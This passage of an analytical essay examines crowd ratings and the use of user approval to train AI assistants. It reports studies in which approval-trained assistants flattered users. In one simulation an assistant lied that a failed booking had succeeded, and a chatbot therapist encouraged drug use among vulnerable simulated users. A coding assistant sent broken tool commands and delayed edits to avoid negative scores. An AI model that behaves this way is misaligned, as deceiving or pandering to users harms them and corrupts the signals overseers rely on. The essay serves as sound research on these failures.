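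With art, a majority vote tended to miss expensive pieces. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Most art is cheap, and each voter allowed for that separately, so the panel counted the same fact many times. The new method in effect required only about 25% of the votes, instead of 50%, to put a high price on a work.

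The "surprisingly popular" method requires more of voters than a thumbs-up does. Somebody must know the right answer, and voters must have a reasonable idea of what others think. If they guess other people's answers at random, the result moves back towards the majority's choice. Voters must also be honest, since they can help an answer win by predicting that hardly anyone will choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying voters under a scoring rule that rewards truthful answers and accurate predictions.

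Another risk is that people underestimate how common a false belief is. If 20% of voters believe a rumour but voters predict on average that only 10% do, the rumour is surprisingly popular. Ideal voters wouldn't make that mistake, but users of a social network might, especially about groups they never meet.

### A balanced group and a plain average

Choosing voters carefully sometimes makes a complicated formula unnecessary. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues took 207 news articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for checking. They hired 1,128 Americans through Mechanical Turk, and each rated the accuracy of 20 randomly chosen articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, spending up to half an hour on each.

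The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. The average rating from 22 laypeople, split equally between Democrats and Republicans and shown the publisher's name, correlated at 0.66 with the average of the three fact-checkers. Averaging the fact-checkers removes some of their noise, which raises the second figure. Using the formula from the wine comparison, we estimate that a fourth fact-checker would correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the other three, slightly better than the crowd did.

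When 26 laypeople rated an article that most fact-checkers called true and another that most did not, they gave the first a higher average rating 86% of the time. This rose to at least 90% for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, and fell to between 74% and 78% for the rest. Individual participants often made mistakes. Democrats and people with more political knowledge agreed more with the fact-checkers, but using only the better raters did not significantly improve the accuracy of a group of 26. Ten ratings cost about 90 cents per article.

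The plain average worked partly because the researchers decided who rated what. In the Community Notes example, note A had 78% approval only because the left supplied four-fifths of its ratings. With equal numbers of raters from each side, its approval would have been 52.5%, below note B's 70%. The site wouldn't have needed to estimate anyone's viewpoint. Allen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where users choose what to rate, as they do on Community Notes. X could invite a balanced random sample of users to rate each disputed note, which would also make it harder for a Telegram channel to swing the vote.

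## User approval as a training signal for AI assistants

Developers have used forum votes to train AI systems, so an assistant could directly learn the mistakes that Stack Overflow voters make. The results for shops, hospitals and forums also suggest several ways that approval from an assistant's own users might differ from the quality of its answers.

### Forum votes as preference data

A preference model predicts how much people would like a reply, just as Meta's model predicts hearts, and its predictions serve as the training signal. Training a preference model usually takes many pairs of replies with the better reply in each pair marked, and paying people to mark them is expensive.

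Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) took millions of such pairs from public websites for *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They scored each Stack Exchange answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added one point if the asker had accepted it. The higher-scoring answer counted as better. This produced 5.8 million training pairs. Another 1.1 million came from Reddit, where the comment with more upvotes counted as better.

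In this formula, acceptance raises an answer's score about as much as doubling its upvotes. Suppose a question about encryption has an insecure answer with 14 upvotes and a secure one with 5, the average scores Fischer and colleagues found on Stack Overflow. The formula gives them 4 and 3 points, so the preference model would be trained to score the insecure answer higher. If the asker had accepted the secure answer, the two would tie and the researchers would not have paired them. The formula also ignores an answer's age, so older answers keep the advantage of having had more time to collect votes.

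The preference models were trained first on votes, then on smaller and more carefully chosen sets of preferences. The first stage helped large models learn later tasks from fewer examples, even tasks that had little to do with forums. It helped more when the models learned to label single answers as good or bad than when they learned to rank them. With 500 pairs of later training data, the models that had learned to label were more accurate by about five percentage points. The researchers suspect that a model often has to unlearn the exact ranking it learned from votes.

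The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset, last updated in March 2023, contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments. It includes a pair only when the later comment has the higher score, which partly corrects for the advantage earlier comments may get from being visible for longer. Its creators warn that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, and that visible scores influence later voters. About 8% of the pairs come from forums for medical and legal advice, which is often a credence good.

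### Current practice

Companies publish little about how much user approval counts in training. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) confirms that the company uses thumbs up and thumbs down to train its models. Sharma, McCain and colleagues write in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that human feedback remains central to training, although developers now also use artificial examples based on written descriptions of how a model should behave. "Human feedback" includes the judgements of paid annotators, so the statement doesn't show how much comes from ordinary users.

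Users sometimes express approval by comparing replies directly. In *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, the blogger ziyunli quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI asked ChatGPT users to choose between two replies millions of times a day and used their choices to train GPT-4o.

Other developers infer approval from what people do. Cursor trains its programming assistant on signals from live use. In a trial, the assistant's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. According to daily.dev, the company releases a newly trained version every five hours.

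Researchers are also testing less obvious signals. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 people as they read replies. Adding these signals raised the accuracy of a preference model from 55% to 64%. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats copying a reply as a sign that the user liked it, while allowing for users who like a reply but have no reason to copy it.

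### Five predictions

The earlier cases suggest five predictions about assistant feedback. The last column gives the state of the evidence from assistants themselves.

| Prediction | Earlier case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding approval increases approval, partly in ways that don't improve quality | Amazon sellers bought five-star reviews | Supported |
| Approval tracks quality better where users can perceive it | Hospitals' Google stars followed patient experience but not safety | Supported |
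| Presentation and confidence earn extra approval | Prestigious brands had more stars at equal test scores | Mixed |
| Immediate approval misses later failures | Askers accepted code that worked but was insecure | Untested |
| The standard behind a rating changes over time | Five stars came to mean "fine" on a freelance site | Supported, but standards rose |

### Approval by any means

The clearest test of the first prediction is the experiment by Han and colleagues at Meta, because they changed how much user approval counted and kept the rest of the training the same. They trained three versions of an assistant, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts. Each version also had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score from a model of trained annotators' preferences, and 0.3 on safety. They then randomly assigned Meta's users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each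 version.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The paper describes the largest fall in helpfulness as 16%, but scores of this kind have no natural zero, so the percentage means little. If they follow the usual scale for preference models, we can convert the difference of 0.25 into a probability:

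1/(1 + e^(−0.25)) ≈ 0.56

Annotators would then prefer a reply from the original version about 56% of the time, which is a modest loss.

The use of "bye" increased because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, even when a user had only typed "ok". Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

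These farewells probably explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. If replies containing "bye" still earned hearts at twice the average rate, their rise from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would increase hearts by only about 2%. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. A warmer tone may be a real improvement for someone who wants company, so it's harder to say how much of this gain was undeserved.

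Cursor had a similar problem with signals from users' behaviour. daily.dev reports that Cursor's assistant learned to avoid negative scores by sending broken commands to its tools. It also learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, presumably because users can't reject an edit that hasn't been made.

OpenAI reported that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

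Each change had looked beneficial to OpenAI on its own. To see how this can happen, suppose a reply's total score is a weighted average of the main signal and user approval. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on user approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
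| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Two changes that each raise the weight on approval by 0.1 are harmless alone but together make the flattering reply win. OpenAI thinks the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the sycophancy, but it doesn't give an estimate of how much each change contributed.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it. The trial was a poor check because it measured the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It has since promised to add one, and to block releases over bad behaviour even when users react positively.

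Companies can also pursue approval directly. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people vote for the better of two replies from anonymous models, and the votes produce a widely cited ranking. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a finding by Singh and co-authors that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the top of such rankings. It also cites work in which a few hundred manipulated votes out of 1.7 million were enough to change the top. The leading models have similar scores, so a fragile order among them doesn't mean that the whole ranking is unreliable.

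### What users can perceive

Users notice an assistant's tone immediately but may not know whether its facts are right. In Meta's tests, when the model that predicted hearts was given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. But Han and colleagues found that it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. This could mean that users' hearts contained little information about accuracy, but the predictor was a fairly small model and may have been unable to recognise accuracy.

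The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by ziyunli, reported that people liked GPT-4o, but that early versions OpenAI had trained heavily on users' choices showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning.

Sharma and colleagues provide more direct evidence from Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They used an AI classifier to find three kinds of conversation among more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down: those that could give users false beliefs, those in which users handed moral judgements to the assistant, and those in which users handed it personal decisions. All three kinds had a higher share of thumbs up than the rated conversations as a whole.

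Some conversations also showed signs that the harm had already happened. When users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, approval was still above average. Approval was well below average when users had followed the assistant against their own values, and many of these users said they regretted it. Some had sent a message the assistant wrote and then felt that it didn't sound like them. Users therefore seem to have withheld approval when they noticed the harm, but not when they were still misled.

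The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. People who confide in an assistant may also rate it more generously, whatever it tells them. The higher approval appeared in every subject area, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The training signal does not always match users' preferences. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts to draw out the same worrying kinds of reply, and had an Anthropic preference model choose the best of up to 32 replies to each. Choosing from more replies did not change the share of worrying ones much. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, which may have offset users' liking for the worrying ones, but the model did not reliably steer away from them either.

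### Formatting, flattery and confidence

Compar:IA, a site run by the French government, works much like Chatbot Arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes on French conversations in which one reply won. They estimated how a reply's features related to its chance of winning, after accounting for which models wrote the two replies.

Replies with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, and replies with one standard deviation more vocabulary variety had 17% higher odds. Between two otherwise evenly matched replies, that would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53% and 54% respectively. These effects are small in a single vote, but they add up when one model uses much more formatting than another. Adjusting for length, formatting and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

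Zilinskas and colleagues then tested whether the adjustment made the ranking more accurate by comparing the original and adjusted rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of models' abilities that doesn't use these votes. Across the 38 models in both, the original ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index. The correlation was 0.70 after adjusting for formatting alone and 0.64 after the full adjustment. These differences are too uncertain to show that adjusting made the ranking worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

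Stronger models may organise their replies better, in which case voters are right to reward the formatting. The link between price and stars on Amazon was ambiguous in the same way. An experiment could separate the explanations by putting parts of a reply in bold without changing its words.

A correlation of 0.72 corresponds to roughly 76% pairwise agreement, compared with 57% for Amazon's stars. The models ranged from small, weak ones to some of the strongest available, and they averaged more than 2,000 comparisons each, so the higher figure doesn't mean that people judge chatbots better than consumer products. Agreement would probably be much lower among the top ten models.

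Formatting may matter more when readers can't judge the content. Bold text was most strongly associated with winning in politics (64% higher odds), law (44%) and health (36%), and least in education (15%). But the estimates for individual subjects are imprecise, and bold text was also linked to winning in programming tasks, where users can often test the answer. The association was much weaker after several exchanges than after one. Users may pay less attention to formatting once they have spent more time with a model, or those who continue a conversation may be more careful readers.

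The evidence on flattery is clearer because it comes from experiments. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher than that of non-sycophantic ones, both in imagined situations and in live conversations. None of these experiments varied how confident a reply sounded while keeping its content the same, so the part of the prediction about confidence remains untested.

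### Failures that appear later

A user can approve of a contract clause in seconds, but its flaws may not appear until there is a dispute. Testing whether early approval misses such flaws would require comparing users' first reactions with what happened weeks or months later. The regretted messages in Claude's data come close to providing this comparison, but Sharma and colleagues could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation.

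Early approval gives some indication of whether users will keep using an assistant. Han and colleagues found that a ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts in a new user's first-day feedback was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The same difference in the share of thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs down with 7% lower odds. But people may keep using an assistant that gives them bad advice, especially if they never learn that the advice was bad.

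Some developers are trying to use signals that take longer to collect. Cursor measures whether an edit stays in the code, which can detect a fault that the programmer finds the next day, but an insecure edit could stay for years. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction but did not explain how it would measure this.

### Standards that rise

Employers on the freelance marketplace became more lenient, partly to avoid harming workers. Standards rose on Chatbot Arena, where a vote doesn't cause anyone to lose a job.

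Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that had not changed. Voters could choose either reply, call a tie or answer that both were bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that people had judged often in both years, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat in 2024, so voters still preferred the same replies but found fewer of them acceptable.

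A change in who voted can't fully explain this. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023. The researchers identified voters by internet address, so some of these voters were probably several people sharing a connection. People may also have asked harder questions. The rise remained after adjustments for the prompts' language and difficulty, but the data don't include the prompts' text, so the adjustments may have missed something. Rising expectations are the most likely cause, as with the $500 headphones.

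Ratings from different years may not be comparable, which matters when a developer combines them for training. Suppose users rejected 15.5% of an old model's replies in 2023 and 18% of a newer model's in 2024. The old model looks better, even though users would have rejected 23.3% of its replies in 2024. A preference model trained on the combined ratings could learn to favour the old model's style.

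Asking users to choose between two replies avoids most of the problem of changing standards. A developer that wants to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can keep collecting them for an unchanged model to measure how far users' standards have moved. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this by correcting each model's ratings for the trend in other unchanged models' ratings. The correction reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 percentage points to 0.19.

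## Where the comparison with assistant feedback fails

Buying a kettle differs from asking an assistant a question in ways that affect how well approval tracks quality. Several of these differences make approval a better guide to quality for assistants, but others make it a worse one, above all how strongly training selects for approval.

### Private thumbs and paired replies

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is normally private and doesn't cause anyone to lose work, so users have less reason to be lenient than employers on the freelance marketplace did once their private scores began to affect freelancers.

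Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and analysed the site's feedback buttons. They found that the design encourages simple, individual messages to the company and discourages discussion among users. They object that this gives the public little say in what assistants are for. But the design has one advantage for accuracy, because users can't see earlier votes and so can't copy them as people did in the music and news experiments.

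Fake praise is less of a problem in assistant feedback than in consumer reviews. A seller gains sales by buying five-star reviews, but a developer who bought thumbs-up for its own model would only spoil its training data. Outsiders may still try to mislead the model, and Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial.

An assistant can also write two replies to the same prompt and ask the user which is better. The same person then judges both, with the same expectations and at the same price, so differences in how strictly people rate don't affect the result. However, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers mostly receive a thumbs up or down on a single reply, not comparisons. Comparisons also don't help when the user can't judge either reply.

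### Expert labels and tests

Developers can combine users' approval with expert labels, safety tests and automatic checks of code. Meta's experiment with hearts shows why this is useful. Han and colleagues found that hearts generally went together with helpfulness but conflicted with safety. The model that predicted hearts sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to an assistant that turns them down. Removing such examples from the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety score.

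An extra check is most useful when its mistakes differ from the users' mistakes. In one simulation by Williams and colleagues, an assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the tool had done, so training on their approval taught the assistant to lie that the booking had worked. When another AI model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, a behaviour the filter was worse at recognising.

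Automatic judges can also reward flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a small model with AI judges that scored replies for values such as supportiveness and empathy. Versions whose judges emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than those whose judges played them down. The researchers deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble, so ordinary instructions might not have this effect.

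### Adapting to each rater

An assistant can answer the same question differently for each user, whereas a seller offers every buyer the same kettle. Doctors can also adapt to their patients, but those who provided more wasteful care didn't get better scores. A model trained on millions of reactions has far more opportunity than a doctor to learn which answers please which users.

In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot therapist on feedback from simulated users. Some of these users gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit such as drug use, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful habits, while it behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change.

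A language model played all the users, and the researchers wrote traits such as gullibility into the vulnerable users' backgrounds, although the result didn't depend on that particular clue. The experiment therefore shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often that result occurs in a commercial product.

A model can target people only if it can tell them apart. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when it can't. They trained a model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then showed it 1,000 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were to blame. Reddit users had already voted on each case, and their verdicts served as the benchmark.

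The original model cleared 34% of the people whom Reddit users had blamed. Each ten-point increase in the share of validation seekers during training raised that figure by three to four percentage points. The trained model still distinguished the guilty from the innocent as well as the original did, but it was more likely to clear both. Asking for honesty hardly helped, since the increase was 11 points for people who asked to be told if they were wrong and 13 for those who made no request.

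When Zhang and colleagues told the model each user's goal during training, it treated users differently according to that goal. It cleared at least 96% of those who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. Hiding users' goals from a model therefore spreads the problem across all users instead of removing it.

The researchers also replaced the simulated users' reactions with an AI judge's rating of the whole conversation. The judge wasn't told what the user wanted, yet the effect fell only from 17 points to 13. The conversation still included the user's responses, so the judge's ratings probably reflected the same preference.

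Commercial assistants increasingly have information about their users. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A conversation with a different person also raised it, so only part of the effect comes from matching the individual. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found about 2.4 times as much sycophancy on science questions when models received stored memories as when they received ordinary chat history.

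Not every model reacts this way. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles did not increase sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout. Personalisation may also change users less than feared. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people ask an assistant for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how people dealt with the assistant came mainly from repeated use, whether or not the assistant was personalised.

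### Few raters and no returns

Very few users rate replies. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), 372 developers at Google rated about 200 of some 36,000 exchanges with a programming assistant, or 0.6%. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports that users gave a thumbs up or down to fewer than 2% of an assistant's research reports. Poor design may be one reason. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 AI products and found that their feedback tools were often hard to locate and confusingly worded.

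The few users who respond may be unusual, and different signals attract different responses. Meta's hearts came mostly from companionship, recommendations and personal writing. When Nam and colleagues used an AI model to classify the tone of the developers' messages, about 7% were negative and 1% positive. Counting hearts would therefore give a company a much more positive impression than reading its users' follow-up messages.

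Developers can partly correct for this by weighting each topic by how often people use the assistant for it, as *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes. Suppose casual chat makes up 20% of conversations but 60% of ratings, and that 90% of its ratings are positive. Work questions make up the rest, and 60% of their ratings are positive. The plain average is 78%, but the weighted one is:

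0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

The correction works only if, within each topic, people are as likely to rate a good reply as a bad one. If annoyed programmers rate more often than satisfied ones, the corrected figure will still be too low.

Sellers also face pressures besides ratings. A buyer can give a blender five stars in the first week and return it for a refund in the second. Poor products lose resale value, and buyers switch to rivals. In training, however, a reply keeps its reward even if the user later discovers that the advice was wrong, unless the developer collects and uses that information.

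Companies do lose dissatisfied customers. In the research assistant's logs, the return rate was 62.3% for reports that an AI judge rated good and 54.7% for those it rated poor. But when someone stops using an assistant, the company rarely knows which reply made them leave. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict than hearts.

### Choosing the best of sixteen replies

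A shopper might choose among a dozen kettles once every few years. A training process can generate many replies to a prompt, keep the one with the highest predicted approval, adjust the model towards it, and repeat this thousands of times. A flaw in the ratings that does little harm to the shopper can therefore have a large effect on the model.

To calculate the effect of one such choice, we measure quality and ratings in standard deviations and assume that both follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of r between them. Each rating is then a mixture of quality and everything else that moves it, such as tone, length and luck:

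rating = r × quality + √(1 − r²) × everything else

The highest of n ratings will on average be some number M of standard deviations above the mean. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit for M of √(2 ln n), which grows slowly. For 16 replies, M is 1.77. Choosing the highest-rated reply raises quality by r × M and everything else by √(1 − r²) × M. If r is 0.22, as for Amazon's stars, we get:

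| Replies to choose from | Quality gained with a perfect measure | Quality gained with r = 0.22 | Rise in everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.39 | 1.72 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.55 | 2.45 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.71 | 3.16 |

The highest-rated of 16 replies is 0.39 standard deviations above average in quality, but 1.72 standard deviations above average in everything else that raises ratings. Choosing the highest-rated of 1,000 replies improves quality less than choosing the best of three with a perfect measure, which would improve it by 0.85 standard deviations.

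The correlation of 0.22 comes from Amazon and may be wrong for assistants. If the correlation were 0.6, quality would rise by 1.06 and everything else by 1.41. But replies from one model to one prompt are probably more alike than competing products are, and comparing similar items lowers the correlation.

A user's good mood can also affect a rating, but a model can't learn anything from it. Han and colleagues trained their predictor on a million examples, which averages out most individual moods. This should make its scores more accurate, but the remaining errors come mostly from things that many raters like, such as a cheerful tone, and a model can learn those.

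Choosing among replies can't by itself create a trick that the model never uses. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains, whether selection finds a rare trick depends on how often the model already uses it and how many replies are written per prompt. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a trick that always wins the highest rating. With 16 replies per prompt, the trick will appear in 1.6% of the winners. If the model learned to copy its winners exactly and the process were repeated, the share would rise to 23% in the second round and 98% in the third.

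Real training is slower than this. Han and colleagues chose among only four replies at a time and penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Even so, over about 10,000 training steps, their most heavily rewarded version learned to say goodbye too often. By comparison, a manufacturer that redesigned its blender in response to reviews might release one new version a year.

### When stronger selection lowers quality

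In the calculation above, quality rises whenever r is positive. An assistant's quality can still fall if pleasing the user conflicts with being accurate, or if the ratings contain extreme errors.

Ratings can match quality overall but conflict with one part of it. If accuracy had a correlation of −0.1 with the rating, choosing the best of 16 replies would lower accuracy by about 0.18 standard deviations. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result that doesn't assume normal distributions. For any trait of a reply:

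change in trait = N × Cov(trait, U^(N−1))

Here N is the number of replies, U is the share of possible replies that score no higher than a given reply, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Selection therefore makes a trait more common if it is concentrated among the highest-scoring replies, even if nobody meant to reward it.

When users are right, an accurate reply also agrees with them. The conflict arises when they are wrong. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in a share p of its replies, and that endorsing it earns d more reward than correcting it. In the idealised version of training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, with β as the strength of training, the share becomes

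p × e^(βd) / (p × e^(βd) + 1 − p)

If βd is 1, training on approval will raise a model's rate of endorsing the belief from 30% to 54%, but a model that starts at 1% will reach only 2.7%. The training is therefore much more dangerous when the model is already inclined to agree.

Extreme errors cause a different problem. If a few bad replies get scores that are far too high, a search through enough replies will find them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated choosing the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 options. As the number of options grew, the true value of the chosen one kept rising when errors were normally distributed, but never rose much above average when errors came from an especially extreme distribution. In *Whether or Where?* (2026), Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that the benefit of selection eventually disappears when true quality has an upper limit and the errors have heavy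 tails, meaning that very large errors are fairly common.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that normally distributed scores can also mislead if they vary more for wrong replies than for right ones. Suppose half of all replies are right. Right ones score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. A reply that scores 2 is right 67% of the time, but one that scores 4 is right only 14% of the time. Generating more replies raises the highest score, so beyond some point the top-scoring reply becomes more likely to be wrong. Gui and colleagues show that choosing it can even be worse than picking a reply at random.

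Gui and colleagues examined real replies scored by a range of models and found that such failures were rare and occurred only in programming tasks. This is good evidence that more selection doesn't always backfire. But the replies had checkable answers, and there were only 32 replies per prompt, so the result may not hold for personal advice or for training that repeats the selection thousands of times.

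### Whether the comparison is too weak to use

Even if all these calculations are correct, consumer ratings may be the wrong place to look for the causes of an assistant's faults. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three openly documented models. Before any training on preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The examples that developers choose for earlier training may therefore matter more than what users like.

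People's preference for agreement also seems fairly weak. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed, the winning reply was more agreeable than the losing one in 28% of cases and less agreeable in 20%. In another dataset, from people recruited in five countries, the figures were 16% and 14%. Much of the preference appeared where the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate.

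These are strong reasons not to blame sycophancy on user approval alone. But Yang and colleagues didn't study models that developers had repeatedly retrained on their own users' reactions. Changing only the weight on users' heart reactions altered how Meta's assistant behaved, and OpenAI thinks that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. A weak preference can have a large effect when training repeatedly selects for it, and models that are already sycophantic have more of the behaviour for training to amplify.

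The preference for agreement also depends on who votes. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, while the people recruited in five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Ratings from an assistant's ordinary users could resemble those of either group.

Amazon's 57% agreement figure can't be assumed to hold for an assistant. A developer can measure agreement for its own assistant by having experts judge pairs of replies that users have already compared, without showing the experts which replies users chose. With 400 pairs, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. Separate samples for cooking, medicine and law would show whether agreement is lower where users find quality harder to judge.
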